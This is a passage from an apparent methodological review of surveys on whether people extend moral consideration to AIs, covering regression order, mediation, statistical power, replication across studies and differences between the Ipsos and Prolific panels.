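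Until such a test exists, the .48 is best read as evidence that people's moral opinions of AIs are consistent with each other. It gives little evidence of where those opinions come from. The problem is milder for techno-animism, because people can believe that objects contain spirits without being committed to treating them fairly. For positive emotions, the problem depends on the emotion. People can feel awe or excitement about an AI and still see it as a tool, but compassion is a response to suffering, so feeling it for an AI comes close to treating the AI as a moral patient.

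### Beliefs about what robots can do

Questions about a robot's capacities are further from the outcome, because they ask what robots are or will be like, not how people should treat them. De Graaf and colleagues asked about three kinds of capacity: affect, cognition, and interaction with the world, such as moving, learning and speaking. The table shows average ratings for the three groups they sorted respondents into. The last two columns give the capacity that best predicted support for rights in each group.

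| Group | Affect | Cognition | Interaction | Sociopolitical rights | Functional rights | Best predictor of sociopolitical rights | Best predictor of functional rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable (99 people) | 3.97 | 5.12 | 6.35 | 5.31 | 6.21 | Cognition, β = .42 | Interaction, β = .37 |
| Middle (245) | 2.53 | 3.93 | 5.75 | 3.34 | 5.19 | Affect, β = .44 | Interaction, β = .28 |
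| Least favourable (93) | 1.65 | 3.10 | 5.23 | 1.84 | 3.32 | Cognition, β = .54 | Cognition, β = .30 |

The groups necessarily differ on rights, because the researchers formed them from opinions about rights and the reasons for granting them. The researchers did not use the capacity ratings to form the groups, so it is informative that the groups fall in the same order on those ratings. The most and least favourable groups differed by about 1.6 standard deviations on affect. The groups did not differ significantly in gender, profession or knowledge of robots.

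Different beliefs seem to matter for different people. In the middle group, those who thought that robots could have feelings were more willing to let them vote or own property. In the other two groups, beliefs about robots' cognition were the better predictor. This is consistent with some people basing political rights on the ability to suffer and others on the ability to reason, but the stepwise method exaggerates such contrasts because it drops a capacity that predicts almost as well as the one it keeps.

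Overlapping predictors can produce misleading results. In the least favourable group, people who attributed more uniquely human traits to robots, such as intelligence and morality, were less willing to grant them sociopolitical rights (β = −.25). Few people can think robots should get the vote because they lack intelligence, so the negative sign probably reflects the overlap between these traits and cognition, which was already in the regression. A coefficient can change sign when the model accounts for a closely related predictor.

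Beliefs about feelings only partly explain moral consideration, since people may also show concern for a machine without thinking that it feels anything. In the study of 26 entities in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, yet they thought it more wrong to mistreat any of the 14 AIs than to mistreat a rock. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes participants who were reluctant to harm an AI and said that doing so was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character. It also considers the possibility that people accept that an AI is sentient and still withhold concern.

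Beliefs about machine minds seem to affect moral consideration for AIs, not just correlate with it. In randomised experiments by Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, reading that one particular AI was sentient increased participants' moral consideration for AIs in general. The effects on support for regulating AI were inconsistent. Reading a description once is a much weaker influence than holding a lifelong belief, but these experiments are the best evidence that changing what people think about machine minds changes how they think people should treat machines.

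### Who gets credit for shared variance

Pauketat and Anthis added techno-animism to the regression before substratism, and emotions last, an order that favours techno-animism. To see how much order can matter, suppose that two beliefs each correlate at .60 with moral consideration and at .50 with each other. Entered alone, either one explains .60² = 36% of the variance. Together they explain

*R*² = (.36 + .36 − 2 × .60 × .60 × .50) ÷ (1 − .50²) = 48%

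The belief entered first is credited with 36% of the variance and the other with only 12%, although the two predict equally well. Their coefficients at entry are .60 and .40.

Substratism had the largest coefficient even though it entered the model after techno-animism, and its lead would probably have been larger if it had entered earlier. Positive emotion had a coefficient of −.29 after 28 other terms had been entered. In a different order, it might have matched or exceeded techno-animism's −.38 in size, so the study doesn't show which of those two matters more.

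Demographic traits entered the model first, so they received credit for whatever they share with beliefs about machines. They still explained only 13% of the variance, so the order of entry can't be the reason they look weak.

### When controlling for beliefs hides the effect of age

Older people may exclude AIs more because they are less inclined to believe that machines will have minds. In that case, the belief is a mediator, a step on the path from age to attitude. The total effect of age is the sum of two parts:

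total effect = direct effect + (effect of age on belief × effect of belief on exclusion)

In the 2021 Prolific study, age had a β of .12 for moral exclusion and −.15 for future mind. The two outcomes correlated at −.58, or about −.57 after adjusting for age. If we treat the age coefficients as correlations, a rough estimate of age's effect on moral exclusion through belief about future mind is −.15 × −.57 ≈ .09, which leaves a direct effect of .12 − .09 = .03.

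A researcher who controlled for beliefs about machine minds would report the .03 and might conclude that age hardly matters. The expected difference in moral exclusion between people forty years apart in age would shrink from 0.6 points to less than 0.2 on the seven-point scale, because the regression would have removed the main reason for the difference. But this adjustment would not make the older person any less likely to exclude AIs.

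Researchers should control for beliefs about machine minds if they want to know whether older and younger people with the same beliefs would still disagree about fairness. They should leave those beliefs out if they want to know whether older people exclude AIs more.

The calculation also assumes that beliefs shape attitudes, but the same three figures would fit if attitudes shaped beliefs. People who don't want to owe anything to machines may deny that machines have minds, as some meat-eaters seem to do with animals. Neither coefficient for age was significant after correction, so the example is more useful for illustrating the method than for estimating the effect.

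The same issue arises in Pauketat and colleagues' *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (2025), which analysed 2,401 AIMS respondents' forecasts, such as how cruelly people will treat AIs. The regressions included age and other demographic traits along with mind perception, anthropomorphism and techno-animism. Mind perception, anthropomorphism and political orientation predicted all six forecasts, and techno-animism predicted five. The paper doesn't single out age as a predictor, but if age affects forecasts through beliefs about machine minds, a regression that includes those beliefs would understate age's total effect. A coefficient for age from such a model isn't comparable with one from a model that contains only demographic traits, so a difference between the two is not a failed replication.

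## How well the associations replicate

An association replicates if researchers find it again in different people who answered comparable questions, with the same sign and an estimate clearly different from zero. Two studies of the same association can easily produce one significant result and one null result, so that difference doesn't by itself make the evidence "mixed".

### Weak associations and small samples

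Statistical power is the probability that a study gets a significant result when the association is real. The correlation in a sample differs from the true one by chance, with a typical error (the standard error) of about 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of people. To be significant at the 5% level, the sample correlation must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true correlation has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out:

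smallest detectable correlation ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) ÷ √(*n* − 3)

With 283 people, this is 2.80 ÷ √280, or about .17. The last column of the table shows how often each sample would detect a true correlation of .08.

| Sample | People | Smallest correlation detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting .08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and Anthis | 283 | .17 | 27% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, one question about rights | about 325 | .155 | 30% |
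| Dreksler and colleagues, whole public sample | 825 | .10 | 63% |
| Pauketat and colleagues, AIMS 2021 after weighting | 942 | .09 | 69% |
| Pauketat and colleagues, AIMS 2024, Ipsos | about 1,100 | .085 | 76% |

If the true correlation is .08 everywhere and three teams test for it with 283, 825 and 1,100 people, all three will get a significant result only 13% of the time. About 80% of the time, only one or two will. We should therefore expect mixed results from a weak but real association. For the smallest study's result to be significant, its estimate has to be at least .12, about one and a half times the true value.

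Pauketat and Anthis calculated that they needed 206 people to detect a small to medium effect with 80% power, and they recruited more to allow for dropouts. But this calculation was for testing whether all the predictors together explain any of the variance, and it assumed that they explain about 11% (*f*² = .12). A sample large enough for that test can still be too small to detect the effect of a single trait.

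Correcting for multiple tests lowers the power further. In one of the regressions, age had the third-smallest *p*-value among 15, so its uncorrected *p* had to be below .01 to be significant. At that threshold, a study of 283 people can reliably detect only correlations of about .20 or more.

### Comparing the estimates instead of the verdicts

Two studies conflict only if their estimates differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose a study of 283 people finds a correlation of .05 (*p* = .40) and a study of 1,100 finds .12 (*p* < .001). The standard error of the difference is

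√(1 ÷ 280 + 1 ÷ 1,097) ≈ .067

The two estimates differ by .07, about one standard error, so they show no sign of conflict. Estimates from studies of these sizes would have to differ by about .13 before we could say they disagree.

The null result adds some support for the association, even though a simple count would put one study for it and one against. A meta-analysis, which gives more weight to more precise studies, would produce a combined correlation of about .11, with a 95% confidence interval of .05 to .16.

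There seems to be no meta-analysis of the traits that predict moral consideration of AIs. One would need to include null results as well as significant ones. Dreksler and colleagues highlight only some of the significant associations in their text and report the full set of coefficients in figures. Averaging only the highlighted results would overstate how strongly each trait is associated with moral consideration.

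### How the studies differ

Even perfectly precise studies could get different results if they used different questions. Harris and Anthis found five earlier papers that surveyed people about whether artificial entities might warrant moral consideration in the future. Agreement ranged from 9.4% to 70% across samples that included students and members of the World Transhumanist Association. Harris and Anthis concluded that general trends were difficult to extract. The more recent surveys are easier to compare, but they still differ in ways that affect the coefficients.

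| | Pauketat and Anthis | Pauketat and colleagues, AIMS 2021 | Dreksler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs that people judged | Robots and AIs in general | Mostly sentient AIs | AIs with subjective experience |
| Traits held constant | Those from the same step and earlier steps | Demographics, then psychological tendencies as well | The other four traits in the regression |
| Correction for multiple tests | Within each regression | Yes | None |
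| Undecided answers | Mostly sliders | Counted as the midpoint | Apparently left out |

Whether a question says that an AI is sentient matters because few people think today's AIs are. Dreksler and colleagues' public respondents put the probability that AI systems already had subjective experience at 16% on average. They said they would need to be about 62% confident that an AI had it before giving the AI at least some moral consideration. A trait that makes people doubt machine minds may therefore predict low concern for AIs in general, but not for an AI that the question describes as able to feel.

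Studies also code gender differently. Dreksler and colleagues kept only men and women in their regressions, while Pauketat and Anthis grouped non-binary participants with women. As with the different measures of diet and AI use, the coefficients compare different groups of people, even if the results tables use the same label.

Whether an association counts as significant can depend on the statistical correction used. In Pauketat and Anthis's study, the association between conservatism and moral exclusion fell just short of significance after correction, but would have been significant by the standard Dreksler and colleagues used.

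Multiple tests are less of a concern in a replication than in a first study. If an earlier study singled out one trait, one outcome and one direction, a later study has only a 2.5% chance of confirming the association by luck, however many other things it tests. The chance is higher if a match on any similar outcome counts as confirmation. Dreksler and colleagues asked about nine protections, rights and responsibilities. If the answers were unrelated, the chance of at least one false confirmation among the nine would be about 20%. The answers are probably related, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 2.5%.

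### What happens to "No opinion"

The AIMS indices count "No opinion" as 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale, partly because Pauketat and colleagues thought excluding undecided people could bias the results. On the main questions about sentient AIs, 14% to 18% of answers were "No opinion".

If indecision is unrelated to the predictor, recording undecided people at the midpoint weakens the correlation only slightly. If a share *u* of people are undecided and the others' opinions average out at the midpoint, the correlation is multiplied by √(1 − *u*). With 17% undecided, this factor is .91, so a correlation of .10 becomes .09.

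The problem is more serious if some groups are more undecided than others. Suppose younger and older people with an opinion both average 5, but 10% of the young and 25% of the old have no opinion and are scored 4. The young then average 0.90 × 5 + 0.10 × 4 = 4.90, and the old average 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.75. The gap of 0.15 points is about a tenth of a standard deviation on the index of concern for how people treat sentient AIs. It looks like a difference in concern, although people with opinions have the same average in both groups. Another team might leave out undecided people, find no gap and report a failure to replicate. The AIMS data are public, so anyone can run the regressions both ways and see how much the choice matters.

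### Repeated waves and independent evidence

The AIMS survey asked largely the same questions in 2021, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, Pauketat and colleagues changed only how people entered "never" and "already happened" when forecasting dates. An association found in several waves is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample, but it could still result from a flaw in the questions, since each wave would repeat it.

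As an illustration, suppose that a particular set of questions typically distorts a correlation by .05, and that chance adds a typical error of .03 in each wave. The typical error of the average over *k* waves is

√(.05² + .03² ÷ *k*)

Adding a second and third wave reduces the error only from .058 to .053, because most of the error comes from the questions. A new set of questions from another team would reduce it more, even with a smaller sample.

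Several publications can use the same respondents. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) lists three papers published in 2025 from AIMS data, on regulation, on expectations of the future, and on the 2021 and 2023 results. A trait that appears in all three has not passed three independent tests. Reanalyses, such as Mendelová's study of the 2021 data, aren't independent tests either. A reanalysis can reveal a mistake in the original analysis or show that a result depends on one choice, but it can't show that other people would have answered the same way.

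Pauketat and colleagues ran both of the surveys that linked science fiction fandom to concern for AIs, using separate data for each. They preregistered both, which limits how far they could adjust their analysis to get the result they expected, but the second survey still isn't independent of the first.

Pauketat and Anthis's study included a kind of replication. An earlier study by Ladak and others had found that people higher in substratism gave AIs less moral consideration, while people who saw more overlap between humans and AIs gave them more. Pauketat and Anthis predicted both results in advance and found them. This is better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards, although Ladak also works on the AIMS survey and commented on their project.

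The surveys by Dreksler and colleagues and by Martínez and Winter come from other teams and use different questions, so their agreement with AIMS on a trait such as politics is stronger evidence than agreement between two AIMS waves. But both teams recruited their public samples through Prolific, as Pauketat and Anthis did. If Prolific participants are unusual, all three teams could get the same wrong answer.

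### Ipsos and Prolific in 2024

For the third AIMS wave, Pauketat and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 1,099 Americans from Ipsos and 1,510 from Prolific. They used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option and weighted both samples to the census, using fewer characteristics for the Prolific sample. The two groups still gave significantly different answers to 82% of the items.

The table shows the gaps on the six indices. The standard deviations are approximate, and "explained" is the share of the gap that respondents' measured characteristics account for.

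| Index | Prolific minus Ipsos (95% confidence interval) | In standard deviations | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception (0–100) | −5.02 (−6.77 to −3.28) | −0.22 | −44% |
| Moral concern for eleven kinds of AI (1–5) | −0.43 (−0.51 to −0.36) | −0.45 | 4.3% |
| Concern for the treatment of sentient AIs (1–7) | −0.23 (−0.35 to −0.10) | −0.14 | −120% |
| Caution about developing sentient AI (1–7) | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.18) | −0.17 | 7.6% |
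| Support for protecting sentient AIs (1–7) | −0.25 (−0.37 to −0.13) | −0.16 | −111% |
| Perceived threat (1–7) | −0.30 (−0.44 to −0.16) | −0.17 | −40% |

The largest gap is in moral concern, at almost half a standard deviation, which is more than the estimated difference between Americans forty years apart in age. The choice of panel also affects answers to policy questions. In the Ipsos sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% on Prolific.

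The two groups also differed in other ways, but these differences do not account for the gaps (see the last column). On Prolific, 64% had talked with an AI, more than twice the share in the Ipsos sample, and 16% reported none of the listed experiences with AI, compared with 48% in the Ipsos sample. The Prolific respondents were also more educated but much poorer (6% had incomes of $100,000 or more, against 47%), and 36% had no religion, against 22%.

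### The decomposition step by step

Average moral concern was 2.94 in the Ipsos sample and 2.51 in the Prolific sample, a gap of 0.43. An Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition can split this gap into a part due to differences in the samples' make-up and a remainder.

The method first fits a regression within each sample, which gives every characteristic one coefficient for Ipsos (*b*ᵢ) and one for Prolific (*b*ₚ). Treating the samples equally, it averages the two coefficients into a common one, *b̄*. It then multiplies this by the difference between the samples' averages on that characteristic (*x̄*ᵢ and *x̄*ₚ) and adds up the products:

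explained part = sum of (*x̄*ᵢ − *x̄*ₚ) × *b̄*

For example, on a 0 to 5 scale of exposure to AI, the Ipsos respondents averaged 1.33 and the Prolific respondents 1.74, a difference of −0.41. The published figures imply that each point of exposure is associated with about 0.09 points more moral concern. Multiplying the two gives about −0.04, or −9% of the gap in moral concern between the two samples. The percentage is negative because the Prolific respondents were less concerned than the Ipsos respondents, although their greater exposure predicts more concern.

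Together, all the characteristics explain 4.3% of the 0.43 points, or about 0.02 points. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel in this total, so a low figure doesn't mean that none of the characteristics matter. The six characteristics for which Pauketat and colleagues report separate figures (age, sex, income, politics, exposure and experiences) add up to −8.4%, so the remaining characteristics must have contributed about +12.7%.

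The total can also be below −100%, as it is for concern for the treatment of sentient AIs. Based on their characteristics, the Prolific respondents should have scored 0.23 points higher than the Ipsos respondents. They scored 0.19 points lower, so something else must account for a difference of 0.42 points, more than twice the observed gap.

What remains after subtracting the explained part has two components:

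remainder = (*a*ᵢ − *a*ₚ) + sum of (*b*ᵢ − *b*ₚ) × (*x̄*ᵢ + *x̄*ₚ) ÷ 2

The first component is the difference between the constants of the two regressions. It would be large if people with identical measured characteristics gave lower answers on Prolific. The second component would be large if a characteristic such as age had a stronger association with concern in one sample than in the other. The published percentages combine the two components.

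Careless answering is one possible reason for the remainder, since people who click at random tend to average near the middle of a scale. The Ipsos averages are closer to the midpoint on four of the six indices but further from it on caution and perceived threat. The Ipsos respondents scored higher on all six, which fits a stronger tendency to agree with statements and choose high numbers, though nobody has tested this explanation.

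The Ipsos sample may also be inaccurate. Its members volunteered for online surveys too, and quotas make them resemble the population only on the characteristics the quotas cover. The panels disagree, so at least one gives a wrong estimate of average opinion, but the disagreement doesn't show how far off each estimate is.

### Wrong averages, right correlations?

A sample can get the average wrong and still get a correlation right. If every person on Prolific answered 0.43 points lower than a similar person elsewhere, the average would be too low, but the difference between liberals and conservatives would be correct. A panel with the right average could also give the wrong correlation with age, for example by overstating concern among the young and understating it among the old.

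Selection into a panel can create such errors. If people join mainly because they enjoy technology or need the money, the members who don't need the money will mostly be people who enjoy technology. Within the panel, higher income would then go with enjoying technology, even if the two were unrelated in the population. Any link between enjoying technology and concern for AIs would then distort the coefficient for income.

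The size of a correlation also depends on how much people in the sample differ, though this may not matter much here. Political views varied more on Prolific (a standard deviation of 1.22, against 1.07 for Ipsos). If each step on the political scale went with the same difference in concern in both samples, a correlation of .12 in the Ipsos sample would be about .14 on Prolific.

The published comparison does not test directly for errors of this kind. The regressions that combine the samples examine the effect of the panel alongside the effects of the characteristics, and the decomposition averages the two sets of coefficients. The coefficients that we can work out from the decomposition, for politics or exposure to AI, therefore describe both panels together and hide any difference between them. A direct test would add a product term:

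concern = *a* + *b*₁ × trait + *b*₂ × Prolific + *b*₃ × (trait × Prolific)

"Prolific" is 1 for respondents from that platform and 0 for the others. The coefficient *b*₂ measures the difference in average concern, and *b*₃ measures the difference in how strongly the trait is associated with concern. If *b*₃ is close to zero, Prolific is a reasonable place to study that trait, even though its samples give inaccurate estimates of how common support is. With samples of these sizes, the test could reliably detect a difference of about .11 between two correlations. It could show that a trait is associated with concern on one panel and not at all on the other, but it could not reliably detect subtler differences. The data from both panels are public, so the test would not require new data.

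### Beyond the United States

There is little evidence from other countries. De Graaf and colleagues surveyed people in Europe and Asia as well as the US, but their sample included only 97 Europeans, too few to reliably detect correlations below about .28 among them. Their analysis of predictors also grouped people by opinion rather than region, so it doesn't show whether a trait that predicts support in the US also predicts it elsewhere. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in many countries, but these researchers' views don't reliably indicate what other people in those countries think.

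Schenk and Müller (2025), in *Earning Their Rights!*, used a stronger recruitment design, combining a convenience sample with a large random sample of Swiss residents. Researchers choose whom to invite to a random sample, so respondents are not limited to people who signed up for paid surveys. However, Schenk and Müller asked which entities deserve moral rights and, judging by the title, focused on the nature of an AI and its social impact. Replicating the findings about religion, diet or science fiction would require measuring those traits in a similar random sample.

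Pauketat reports that the Sentience Institute ran another AIMS wave with a supplement in 2025 and is studying substratism, the effects of stories about AI, and interactions with robots in Japan. The forthcoming data from the 2025 wave could show whether the American associations still hold after several years of rapid change in AI.
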